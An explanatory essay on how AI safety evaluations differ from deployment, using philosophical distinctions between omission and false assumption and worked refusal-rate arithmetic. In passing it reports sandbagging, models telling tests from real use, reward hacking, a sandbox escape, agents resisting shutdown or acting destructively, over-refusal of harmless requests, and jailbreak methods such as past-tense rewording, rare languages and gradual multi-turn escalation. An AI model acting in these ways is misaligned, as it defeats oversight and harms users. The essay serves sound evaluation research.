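# What AI safety evaluations leave out and what they wrongly assume about deployment

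## What a safety evaluation is and what it simplifies

A safety evaluation is a test meant to show whether an AI system can cause, or tends to cause, harm. The systems tested are mostly large language models and agents. A large language model is a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and then produces text of its own. An agent is a language model running in a loop with access to tools such as a web browser. Developers evaluate these systems before release and publish the results in a document called a system card. Government institutes and independent firms also run evaluations.

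Evaluation results can affect how developers release a model. In 2025 several developers added extra safeguards to new models at release because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts.

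Evaluators want to know what a system can do, what it tends to do, and whether the safeguards around it work. A capability test might measure whether a model can find a flaw in a piece of software and write code to exploit it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition from philosophy that a system has the capability to do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". The paper also distinguishes competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it on a given occasion). A model can fail a test despite having the competence, so an evaluator who wants to conclude that it lacks the competence has to show that the test gave it a fair chance to succeed. Much of the work in capability testing is therefore elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until the model performs at the level the evaluation is meant to measure.

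A propensity test measures what a system is likely to do when it could act in several ways, such as whether it deceives or flatters. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) introduces benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks used to compare systems) for four tendencies, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters outside one's knowledge. Among systems of similar capability, performance on tasks varied predictably with these tendencies.

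Safeguards are technical measures, such as training a model to refuse or filtering its answers, that developers use to try to keep users from getting harmful help. Evaluators test safeguards by attacking them, a practice called red-teaming.

Nearly all safety evaluations examine behaviour because, as *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) explains, nobody yet understands AI models' internals well enough to judge safety from them. Evaluators therefore observe how a system behaves in situations they have staged, and must infer everything else.

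### The parts of a test

The vocabulary here largely follows *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The smallest unit of a test is the item, a single question or task. The evaluator gives it to the model as a prompt, sometimes preceded by a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a product's operator writes and the user normally doesn't see.

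When the test is of an agent, the model also has tools and a scaffold, which is the software that runs the model, carries out its tool calls and manages the information it is given. Agents that run code usually do so in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that keeps them from affecting anything outside it. The evaluator also chooses settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and reasoning effort, which controls how much intermediate reasoning the model does before it answers.

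The last component is the scoring rule. An answer key is enough to score multiple-choice items, but for open-ended answers, a person or a second language model (the "judge") has to apply a rubric.

Any of these choices can change the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how scaffolds affect measured safety, found that the scoring method could create an apparent effect or reverse it, and it lists 29 choices an analyst has to make. The Network also warns that the same underlying model may have materially different capabilities depending on which company hosts it.

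### One request, in a test and in use

Suppose a benchmark includes the question "Which household cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed?" The question is invented, but the following test conditions are ordinary. The model receives the question in English as a single message, with no system prompt, earlier conversation or tools. No real user wants to know the answer or will mix the products. The model answers once, or perhaps three times, at a temperature of zero, and a judge model scores the answer against a rubric.

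Now a hotel chain gives its housekeeping staff an assistant built on the same model, and a cleaner types in the same question. These are the deployment conditions that may differ:

- Who is asking, and why. The cleaner wants to avoid the gas, while someone else might want to make it. Most capability and propensity tests probe isolated prompts, *Safe for Whom?* (2025) objects, although safety in use depends on who the user is and what the user intends.
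- The language. The cleaner may write in Amharic. Bengio and colleagues cite one study in which models answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States correctly and 12% of those about Ethiopia. They add that a prompt in a language uncommon in the training data can sometimes get past safeguards. (Their evidence stops at December 2025, so the figures describe older models.)
- The number of messages. The question may come fifteenth in a long exchange about something else. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, review work in which attackers spread a harmful goal over many innocent-looking messages, so that a check on each message separately finds nothing wrong. Theirs is a perspective piece and adds no measurements of its own.
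- Tools and memory. If the hotel's assistant can order stock, a mistaken answer can turn into a delivery. If it keeps notes between sessions, something false or malicious from last week can return as settled knowledge.
- Safeguards. The product has a system prompt and probably filters around the model. A test may have run with all of these switched off, or with some of them on, and the Network asks evaluators to record which and to justify the choice.
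- Opposition. An attacker who meets a refusal rewords the request and tries again, and may learn from the refusal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions a single competition that turned up tens of thousands of exploits against the guardrails of AI products already in use.
- How often. Sampling a prompt one to three times is cheap and lets a benchmark cover many kinds of risk, but it gives no estimate of how frequently the system fails under repeated use, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out. The arithmetic is unforgiving. A fault that appears in one answer in 10,000 will escape three independent samples 99.97% of the time, and will turn up about a hundred times in a million uses.
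- Who acts on the answer. The cleaner may simply do as it says. Users often accept wrong recommendations, according to studies that Kasneci and Kasneci collect, and an organisation may keep a human reviewer who has neither the time nor the authority to overrule the system.

An evaluator who tries to close most of these gaps by copying a real request word for word will still be missing the request's surroundings. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) follows earlier work in distinguishing the realism of a task from the realism of its environment, and describes an experiment that isolates the environment. The experiment starts from 50 real sessions in which safety researchers worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An automated auditor receives an instruction derived from the researcher's first message and tries to re-create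 the rest of the session. Each re-creation is then compared with the original for realism twice, with the order swapped. Because the task is the same in both, the comparison measures the realism of everything around it.

### Why designers simplify

Money is the most obvious reason to simplify an evaluation, since specialists and long sessions with real users are expensive. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) describes human evaluation as unaffordable at scale for organisations with small budgets, and fully automatic evaluation as prone to miss context, especially for less-resourced languages and under-represented groups. Similarly, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology states in a January 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that automated benchmarks cannot meet every aim of an evaluation but are particularly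 useful where time, expertise or resources are short. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a decision to automate pushes evaluators toward whatever a machine can score, and so can change what they measure.

Designers also want a test that they can repeat. A conversation with a real person never happens the same way twice, but a test with a fixed prompt in a sandbox comes close. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) distinguishes between reproducing a result, where someone reimplements the method and gets similar numbers, and reproducing an inference, where someone varies the set-up and the wider conclusion still holds. Simplifying a test makes the numbers easier to reproduce but does little to support the wider conclusion. To check that conclusion, an evaluator has to put back some of the variation that the design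 removed.

Comparing models is another reason to use uniform test conditions. If two developers attack their own systems with different prompts and count successes differently, their figures don't show which system is safer. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) cites research by Chouldechova and colleagues which found that comparisons of attack success across systems often rest on measurements that are not comparable or have low validity. But uniform conditions can also be unfair. The Network would always hold the scoring constant but is less strict about prompts, since a prompt that suits one model badly reveals little about what that model could do.

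Evaluations also simplify because realistic tests can be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues note that to find out whether a model can help with weapons development, an evaluator may have to prompt it to do parts of that work. Evaluators therefore use stand-in tasks, and sandboxes in place of real networks. Even these precautions can fail, as they did in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the incident strengthened calls for test environments that more closely resemble the real world. It is also a strong argument for isolating tests, but an evaluator cannot make a test both fully realistic and fully isolated.

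Under the Network's guide, a protocol should reflect the conditions of use "as far as is practical". That limit comes early because realistic tests can be expensive, dangerous, and hard to repeat or compare.

### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues conclude that performance on tests before deployment does not reliably predict either usefulness or risk in the real world. They call this mismatch the "evaluation gap" and give three main reasons for it.

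Many benchmarks do not measure what their designers say they measure. A model can use a shortcut to reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The training data for many models may also have included the test questions, and most developers neither track nor disclose this overlap. In experiments, models have also deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

Even a sound score may not predict how a model behaves in use. The clearest case in the Report is a set of language models that researchers fine-tuned (trained further) to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the originals. In a second case, models with strong scores gave unsafe or ambiguous clinical answers across more than 300,000 real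 interactions. This case shows that such failures happen in use, but without a rate it doesn't show how large the gap between scores and behaviour is.

The last reason is that nobody can anticipate every way a model might fail. In one study, rewriting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get around safety training.

The Report also says that since its previous edition in January 2025, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected.

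Evaluations can overestimate or underestimate what happens in deployment. According to the Report, tests in controlled settings often overestimate how useful a system will be. For harm, the *Singapore Consensus* describes most risk evaluations as biased toward underestimating the worst case. An evaluator therefore cannot correct for the gap by raising or lowering every score by a standard amount.

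Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) have tried to measure part of it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They then compared the rate of misbehaviour in these replies with the rate after release, analysing about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments in all. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time across all the kinds of misbehaviour tracked. OpenAI's usual test, made of prompts that had provoked bad behaviour before, covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those categories, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%, barely better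 than chance.

That is strong evidence that the choice of prompts matters for forecasting, though it comes from only one company's chat traffic and excludes business customers and programming tools. Even with real prompts, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. Its largest error was for a form of reward hacking (gaming a measure of success instead of doing the task). It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

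*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as "an inference from observed test performance" to behaviour under conditions outside the test. The inference needs enough samples, inputs that represent real use, and results that generalise beyond the particular test items. No test reproduces every condition of use, so a difference between test and deployment does not by itself show whether a claim based on the test is valid. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) proposes checking whether each of a benchmark's assumptions holds where the system will be used.

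Some differences between evaluation and deployment are omissions, where the evaluation leaves out a condition of deployment. Others are false assumptions, where the evaluation is designed as if deployment had a feature it lacks. The two can be hard to tell apart, as the cleaner's question shows. In the benchmark, the question appeared once, in English, and no real person was asking it. It is hard to know whether the designer left other languages, repetition and the person out of account, or assumed that real use would be like the test.

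## Leaving a condition out and getting it wrong

Philosophers had to separate omissions from false assumptions long before anyone tested a language model. Critics have objected, for different and often confused reasons, to how theories of justice simplify people and how scientific models simplify nature. With some adaptation, the definitions philosophers worked out in reply also resolve much of the difficulty about the cleaner's question.

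### Definitions from ethics and the philosophy of science

The political philosopher Onora O'Neill drew the distinction in 1987, in reply to a common complaint that modern ethical theories are too abstract. *Justice, Gender and International Boundaries* (O'Neill, 1989) applied it to theories of justice. Critics had objected that liberal theories ignore differences of sex, nationality and power, and so tend to suit people who already have power. O'Neill answers that there is nothing wrong with ignoring differences, and that every description ignores some. A principle of justice that abstracts from sex does not depend on anyone's sex, so it can cover women and men alike.

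O'Neill thinks the critics noticed a real fault but gave it the wrong name. The theories also described people as better informed, more consistent, better at calculating and more independent of one another than real people are. She calls such reasoning idealized because its conclusions depend on people having these falsely added features, so it does not apply to people who lack them.

One of O'Neill's examples is *A Theory of Justice* by John Rawls, in which imaginary people choose principles for their society without knowing their own wealth, talents or social position. Leaving out these facts is abstraction. But Rawls also needs these people to care about later generations, so he suggests thinking of them as heads of families. She objects that this assumes one member of a family can justly represent the others, so the theory can't be used to ask whether families are just to the women in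 them. She calls this "idealization masquerading as abstraction": the theory appears to apply widely but excludes people who don't match its description of them.

Philosophers of science also apply the terms "abstraction" and "idealization" to models. Martin Jones (later Thomson-Jones) gave the standard definitions in 2005. Abstraction is "a matter of complete silence" about the features that a model leaves out (quoted in Sánchez-Dorado 2025, *Abstraction as Strategy for Worldmaking*). Idealization "requires the assertion of a falsehood" (quoted in Stuart and Kozlov 2024, *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing*). Sánchez-Dorado doubts that anyone can separate the two cleanly in practice, but she describes the distinction much as Jones does.

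Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology*, takes nearly the same view. On his account, a person who abstracts ignores some details but still gives a literally true description, while a person who idealizes imagines the thing to have features it clearly lacks. Every description has to leave out some detail, but idealizing is always optional. A single description can do both, though not with respect to the same feature. His example is a simple model of natural selection that describes a population only by how common the variants of one gene are, which is an abstraction. The model also treats the population as infinitely large and free of mutation, and both of these assumptions are idealizations.

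Arnon Levy refined this account in 2018. As Stuart and Kozlov report his view, one description is more abstract than another if it is less informative about the same thing, so "mammal" is more abstract than "red-tailed chipmunk". Omission is then a matter of degree. Every description leaves something out, so the useful questions are which of two descriptions leaves out more and whether a description has enough detail for its purpose. Levy's other refinement concerns the difference between idealizing and making a mistake.

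### A sliding block

A problem from school physics contains both kinds of simplification. A block slides down a plane sloped at 30 degrees. The textbook calls the plane frictionless and doesn't mention its colour. The block's acceleration is then g sin θ, or about 4.9 metres per second squared, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and θ is the angle of the slope.

Now suppose that the plane is red. The student can note this next to the answer without changing anything. Suppose instead that the plane has a friction coefficient μ of 0.2. The acceleration is then g(sin θ − μ cos θ), or about 3.2 metres per second squared, so the student has to cross out the word "frictionless" and the old answer.

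The textbook leaves the plane's colour open, which is an omission. It would be idealizing if it described the plane as having no colour at all. *Abstraction, idealization, operationalization* (2026) gives the similar example of a table that reflects no light, which conflicts with all our experience of tables.

The acceleration given by g sin θ is right only if friction is zero, whereas the object's colour makes no difference. Friction is easy to misclassify because the expression contains no symbol for either. Godfrey-Smith makes the general point that when scientists want an equation without friction, they usually have to imagine the friction away, even if they describe themselves as having merely "omitted" it. Looking for a missing word or symbol is therefore a poor way to tell which kind of simplification someone has made.

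The distinction also requires that a model be able to lack a property without including its opposite. In *Is All Abstracting Idealizing?*, Nicholaos Jones (2008) works out what would follow if this were impossible. Suppose an object's temperature is 300 kelvin, and a model that leaves this temperature out automatically includes the property of not being at 300 kelvin. The model would then contain something false, because the object doesn't have that property. The same would be true of every feature that any model left out, so all omissions would be false assumptions.

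Everyday speech makes it hard to see the difference between leaving a condition out and getting it wrong. Someone who says that the cat in a model "does not have a full-length tail" seems to mean that the tail is short, but could mean only that the model doesn't specify its length. Similarly, a system card with no results for Amharic does not imply that nobody will use the AI model in Amharic.

### A test run and a claim about it

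None of these philosophers was writing about AI tests, and their definitions do not transfer directly. A textbook can leave the colour of a plane open, but a real plane in a laboratory has some colour and some friction. Likewise, every prompt in a test run is in some language and follows zero or more earlier messages. The temperature setting has a value, which is the software's default if the evaluator didn't choose one. The lack of a system prompt is also a condition under which the model produces its answer.

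So a run can't leave out language or get it wrong. If the evaluator wrote every prompt in English, that is simply a fact about the run. Mäki (2019), in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions*, compares idealizations to experimental controls, which hold one factor constant or keep it out so that the experimenter can study another. Nobody thinks a control is an error or a lie. A chemist who works at exactly 20 degrees makes a mistake about temperature only if she reports her result as if it held at every temperature.

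Whether a simplification leaves a condition out or gets it wrong depends on what someone claims about the system based on the run. We therefore couldn't classify the simplifications in the cleaner's question at the end of a benchmark run from its description alone. We knew how the designer had put the question to the model, but not what anyone had concluded from the answers.

An invented example shows how much depends on the conclusion. An evaluator sends a model 500 harmful requests, each of them a single message in English, and the model refuses 490. She could report this in several ways:

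- The model refuses 98% of these requests.
- The model refuses about 98% of harmful requests that come as single messages in English.
- The model refuses 98% of harmful requests.

The narrowest claim doesn't cover other languages, longer conversations, or any English request outside the 500. It would still be true if the model helped everybody who asked in Amharic.

The middle claim extends from the 500 requests to others of the same type, so it depends on the 500 being a fair sample. If the evaluator had drawn them at random from all such requests, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 96.4% to 98.9%. If she wrote them herself, she can't calculate such an interval, because she has no guarantee that real users ask for the same things in the same way. In either case, the claim does not cover Amharic.

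The broadest claim is different, even though it doesn't mention language or length either. Let *s* be the share of harmful requests in real use that are single messages in English, and let *r* be the model's refusal rate on all the others. If the 98% figure holds for single English messages in general, the real overall refusal rate is

*s* × 0.98 + (1 − *s*) × *r*

and it falls short of 98% by

(1 − *s*) × (0.98 − *r*).

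This product is zero only if *s* is 1, which means that users who make harmful requests send only single messages in English, or *r* is 0.98, which means that the model refuses their other requests just as often. Because *r* is an average, it could also be 0.98 if the model refused less often in Amharic and more often in long conversations, but an evaluator who has tested neither has no reason to expect the differences to cancel. Anyone who makes the broadest claim must therefore assume either that these users write only single messages in English or that language and length make no difference.

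Suppose that both assumptions are false. In use, 70% of harmful requests are single English messages, and the model refuses 80% of the rest. The overall refusal rate is then 92.6% rather than 98%, so the model answers 7.4% of harmful requests instead of 2%, nearly four times as many.

The sentence "The model refuses 98% of harmful requests" is therefore like the expression g sin θ. It doesn't mention language, just as the expression has no symbol for friction, and each is correct only under an unstated condition. It is also an example of O'Neill's masquerade, because a figure for people who write short messages in English appears to apply to everyone.

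Levy's point about degree applies to the claims as well. The evaluator can describe her run as 500 harmful requests, as 500 in English, or as 500 in English at a temperature of zero with no system prompt. Each description is less abstract than the one before, and she could keep adding detail. But no amount of detail about the run would justify the broadest claim, which is wrong about the requests she did not send.

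### Adding the missing fact

The definitions lead to a practical test, which is whether the truth about a feature can be added to a claim without contradicting it. O'Neill argues that when people abstract from a feature, their reasoning doesn't depend on it, so supplying the missing information can't undermine that reasoning. Stuart and Kozlov similarly observe that scientists who leave details out of a model without misrepresenting anything can put them back, and that their conclusions are better justified as a result. A false assumption doesn't allow this, because the truth about the feature contradicts part of the claim.

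So an evaluator can add a true statement about deployment to a claim and see whether she has to withdraw anything. If she does, the claim contained a false assumption; otherwise it only omitted the feature. The student applied this retraction test to the sliding block, keeping the old answer after adding that the block was red but replacing it after adding friction.

We can apply the same procedure to the 500 requests by adding that 30% of harmful requests in use are longer or in other languages, and that the model refuses 80% of those. "The model refuses 98% of these requests" is still true, and so is the claim about single messages in English. The addition only tells the reader more. But "The model refuses 98% of harmful requests" is false, and the figure has to be corrected to 92.6%.

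Before release, an evaluator often doesn't know the relevant facts, but she can still check whether her claim depends on them. She can suppose that some users write in Amharic and that the model refuses less often when they do. If she would then have to retract anything, her claim depends on a condition, even though she doesn't yet know whether the condition holds. To find out, she has to look at the deployment. A company might put the model behind a form that accepts one English message at a time and keeps no history. For that product, "refuses 98% of harmful requests" could be correct, provided that the 500 requests in the evaluation resembled what its users send. If someone applies the same claim to a multilingual chatbot, it contains a false assumption.

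The retraction test does not measure how much harm a simplification does. On an air track, where a cushion of air carries the moving block, "frictionless" is false, but an answer that assumes it is still very nearly right. "Refuses 98% of these requests" contains nothing false, yet a developer who relied on it could miss that the model gives dangerous help to anyone who writes in Amharic. Godfrey-Smith draws a similar distinction, noting that a heavily idealized description can be good for its purpose and a nearly accurate one can be bad.

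An evaluator can always remove a false assumption by making a narrower claim, but the narrower claim is less useful. A developer deciding whether to release a chatbot wants to know how it will respond to its users, and how it responded to 500 particular messages does not settle that. The people who need an answer press for the broader claim, so evaluators are unlikely to keep to the narrow one.

She could also make the claim conditional by saying that if users sent only single messages in English, the model would refuse about 98% of the harmful ones. The facts about real users don't make this claim false, but they do make it irrelevant to those users. O'Neill describes this fault when she writes that idealized reasoning does not apply where its assumptions fail. Jones's definition fits the unconditional claim better because it requires an asserted falsehood. In practice, people can easily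 drop the "if" when they turn a technical appendix into a headline, which leaves the broadest claim again.

Mäki objects to both philosophers that idealizations are not assertions about the world. An economist who sets a country's exports to zero, he argues, isn't claiming that the country has no foreign trade. She may be claiming only that its trade is small enough to ignore for her purpose, which could well be true. His objection is a good reason not to read every simplification in a test design as a statement of what the designer believes. The retraction test still works, because it can be applied to whatever the designer does claim. If she claims that messages in other languages are too few to matter, one can add the number of such messages and see whether she has to retract the claim.

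### Taking a false assumption back out

Filling in an omission takes one more sentence. Removing a false assumption, which philosophers call de-idealization, can take much more work. It is easy for the sliding block, because physicists know which term to add for friction. For the refusal rate, the evaluator needs both *s* and *r*. She might get *s* from records of an earlier product, but to get *r* she has to run new tests in other languages and in longer conversations, which is the work she avoided by simplifying.

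*Abstraction, idealization, operationalization* holds that no procedure can lead from an idealized concept back to the real one, because if there were one, nobody would need the idealization. That seems too strong, since physics teachers know how to put friction back and still begin with frictionless planes because students find them easier. But the claim does fit many evaluations, where designers simplify because they don't know how to model what they leave out.

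There is also some dispute about whether scientists must be able to remove an idealization to be justified in using it. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that the standard philosophical account of removing idealizations has itself become too idealized. Using examples from physics, they argue that scientists may have other ways to show that a model supports conclusions about the world.

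The refusal rate offers a simple illustration of how this could work. Suppose the evaluator knows that 99% of harmful requests to a certain product are single messages in English. She has no idea how the model handles the remaining 1%. In the worst case it refuses none of them, and the overall rate is 0.99 × 98%, or about 97%. She can therefore defend "roughly 98%" without a single test in another language. If the share were 70%, the same worst case would be 68.6%, and she would have to run the tests. (The calculation concerns only the average rate. If the 1% includes requests for help with a biological weapon, the average is the wrong thing to look at.)

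### Assumptions that the designer knows to be false

Levy and Mäki both distinguish idealizing from being mistaken. Jones's definition doesn't require anyone to know about the falsehood, but for Levy, whether something is an idealization depends closely on what the person making it knows and intends. Mäki calls idealizations strategic falsehoods, which their users know from the start are false and accept for a purpose. He distinguishes them from errors, which people believe; lies, which people tell to deceive; and hypotheses, which people put forward to find out whether they are true.

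Four teams could publish the same 98% result and treat all users as writing in English, each for a different reason. The first knows that a third of its users write in other languages, but wants only a quick comparison between two versions of a model and is content to use English. The second believes its product is sold only to English speakers because it hasn't heard about last year's expansion into Ethiopia. The third knows about the expansion and hopes customers won't ask. The fourth suspects that language doesn't affect refusals and has ordered tests in ten languages to find out.

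The teams respond differently when someone produces a log of what users really write. The team that was mistaken withdraws its claim, and presumably so does the team that was caught deceiving its customers. The team with the hypothesis gives it up if the new tests contradict it. But the team that was idealizing already knew its assumption was false, so it won't drop the assumption merely because someone points that out. It may drop it later, perhaps because it can now run a better test. Mäki uses this difference in response to distinguish idealizations from the other cases.

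Mäki also reserves the word "idealization" for assumptions that involve some kind of perfection, usually an extreme value such as zero or infinity. "No user writes in another language" qualifies because it sets a share to zero. Setting the share at 10% when it is really 30% would not qualify, even if the team chose the wrong number deliberately. This restriction matters little for a safety evaluation, because a wrong share throws off the refusal rate in the same way whether or not it is zero.

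A deliberate assumption can turn into an error even if its wording stays the same. Godfrey-Smith observes that people can idealize without recognising that they are doing it. He also describes a typical mistake, in which people pretend for simplicity that some features of a system do not exist, do well with the simplified description, and then infer that there is nothing more to the system. A benchmark team could make this mistake. Its founders test only in English to save money, and they know they are leaving out other languages. A few years later, their successors have a long series of comparable scores, no record of why the tests were in English, and the impression that the benchmark measures how often models refuse harmful requests in any language.

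The retraction test would expose the false assumption in either period, but it can't show whether the people responsible were aware of it, because it only compares a claim with the facts about deployment. Finding out what they knew requires asking them or finding a written record. Their awareness matters to anyone who relies on the result, because the founders could have warned readers about other languages or estimated how far the real rate might fall below 98%, while their successors have no reason to do either until somebody shows them the log.

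## What evaluations say nothing about

A claim can pass the retraction test and still omit most of what a developer needs to know before a release. Common safety evaluations don't measure what an agent would do with more powerful tools, how a model handles harmless requests, what happens later in a conversation, or how often a rare failure occurs. Researchers have measured some of these things, usually with a different kind of test, and the results can differ considerably from the original scores.

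### Agents with limited tools

Unlike a chatbot that only produces text, an agent can delete a file or send money. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks that test whether agents act safely. It classifies each benchmark by features such as how realistic its environment is, what tools the agent has and where the danger comes from.

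In 34 of the 40 evaluations, the agent works in what the review classes as a sandbox, often with stand-in tools. For example, AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, has 104 synthetic tools. In four others, the agent uses real software inside a container, a sealed-off part of a computer. In one, it works with live systems. In the last, a language model makes up the tools' responses.

The agent has a fixed, limited set of tools in 26 of the benchmarks. Only 13 either give it broader access, such as the ability to run its own code, or let it plan over many steps and remember earlier sessions. A good score on most of these benchmarks therefore doesn't show what the same model would do with a command line, a memory and somebody's real email account.

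Li and colleagues found consistently more unsafe behaviour in benchmarks with more realistic environments than in less realistic ones that test similar risks. But the more realistic group has only five benchmarks, which also differ from the rest in their tasks and scoring, so we can't tell from this comparison whether realism itself made the difference. Someone would have to run the same tasks in both kinds of environment to find out.

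SafePro, one of the benchmarks in the review, provides better evidence that knowing what is unsafe doesn't stop a model from doing it. It gives agents 275 tasks from 51 occupations. Most models acted unsafely in about half of the tasks or more, even though they understood which actions were unsafe. Adding safety instructions to the prompt lowered the rate by only 5–10%. An evaluator who only asked these models questions about safety would have learned little about how they act.

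The benchmarks also cover some sources of danger more than others. In 13, the agent encounters malicious text planted in a web page, an email or another part of its environment, and in four, a user asks for something harmful. Only six test for dangerous tendencies in the agent itself, such as resisting shutdown.

A model that resists one kind of danger may not resist another. When Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks, the four rankings showed no sign of agreement. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.10. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0.25 for four random ones. The benchmarks could all be sound, since they cover three kinds of risk and refusing a harmful user may take different abilities from ignoring a planted instruction. But a developer who chooses the safest model on one benchmark has no reason to expect it to do well on the others.

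Robustness is the least covered of the ten kinds of risk in the review. It includes whether an agent behaves the same way in equivalent situations and whether an early error grows into a larger one.

A short test also can't reveal problems that arise, even without an attacker, when an agent works for a long time. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window fills up, the scaffold typically replaces older material with a summary, which can drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions and resisted being shut down. They also cite research in which refusal rates shifted by 30–70% when the context reached 100,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) or more.

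### Harmless requests and people who need help

Twenty-four of the 40 benchmarks measure only unsafe behaviour, so an agent that refused every task would be useless but still get a perfect score on them.

An evaluation that measures only how often a model refuses harmful requests leaves out how often it refuses harmless ones. This counts as an omission under the retraction test because adding the missing figure wouldn't require the evaluator to withdraw anything. Suppose she reports that a model refuses 98% of the harmful requests in her test, and it also refuses 40% of harmless ones. Her report is still correct, but a developer who had been planning to release the model would probably change its mind on learning the second figure.

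Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends that evaluators measure whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. Counting refusals doesn't measure this, because a refusal doesn't always make harm less likely. Business Standard describes the post's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide or self-harm. The model would do well on a test that counts refusals, but a person with suicidal thoughts may need an empathetic answer and directions to human help.

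Anthropic recommends counting both kinds of mistake, helping with harmful requests and refusing legitimate ones. Some developers already do, including Anthropic, whose system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has separate sections for harmful requests, harmless requests and requests with ambiguous context.

Counting both kinds of mistake still doesn't show whether a model responds well to the suicidal person, because the model could answer without refusing and still answer badly. To score the answer, an evaluator needs a description of a good one. This is why Anthropic also recommends that specialists in the subject, such as psychologists or biologists, help design the tests.

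### After the first message

Many tests end after one answer. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic's objection that people extract harmful information from a model by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. In the post's example, a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner.

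In Anthropic's proposed test, a language model plays the user and reacts to what the tested model has just written, so the conversation can develop differently each time instead of following a fixed script. The evaluator then judges the entire conversation, and the tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point, according to Business Standard.

This scoring rule suits a case in which one bad answer is enough to do harm, but it makes the result hard to compare with a single-message score. Suppose each reply has a 1% chance of being inappropriate, however long the conversation has gone on. A test of single messages will find a failure rate of about 1%. A test of conversations with 20 replies will find that

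1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

of them fail, if the replies are independent. The model has had 20 chances to fail instead of one, but it hasn't become any less safe as the conversation went on. An evaluator who wants to know whether it does become less safe has to compare the failure rate on later replies with the rate on the first.

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026), two researchers at Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 commercial models against single-message attacks and attacks spread over several messages. The models ranked differently on the two tests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed about 18% of the time against single messages and 73% against longer attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Amazon's three Nova models failed less often against longer attacks than against single messages,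 and one of them had the lowest failure rate of the 15 models against longer attacks, at about 8%.

Extra chances to fail can only raise a model's failure rate, so the improvement in Amazon's models suggests that the two sets of attacks differed in more than length. Those differences may also have caused some of the increase for other models. Still, over half of the models had a gap of at least 15 percentage points in either direction, so a single-message score can't replace a test of longer conversations.

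### Failures too rare to appear

The evaluator in the earlier example sent a model 500 harmful requests. A model with a small failure rate could easily refuse all 500, so that result would not show that the model never fails.

If the model fails on a proportion *p* of such requests, the chance that it gets through 500 of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence, the evaluator sets this chance to 5%:

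(1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.006.

A model that fails 0.6% of the time would fail about 6,000 times in a million similar requests, but it would still pass a 500-request test without a failure about once in 20 attempts. After *n* requests with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. To show that a model fails on fewer than one request in 100,000, an evaluator would therefore need about 300,000 requests without a failure.

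Like the 98% figure, this limit applies to real use only if she drew the test requests at random from the requests users make.

A sample of 500 replies can miss misbehaviour that occurs in deployment. Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.4 misbehaved in ChatGPT after its release. The most common of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked was presenting information as true when the model's own reasoning indicated that it wasn't. This happened in about 322 of every 100,000 replies, so a random sample of 500 would contain no case of it about 20% of the time. Disallowed sexual content appeared in 110 of every 100,000 replies and would be missing from 58% of such samples. Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide appeared in 3.7 of every 100,000 and would be missing from 98%.

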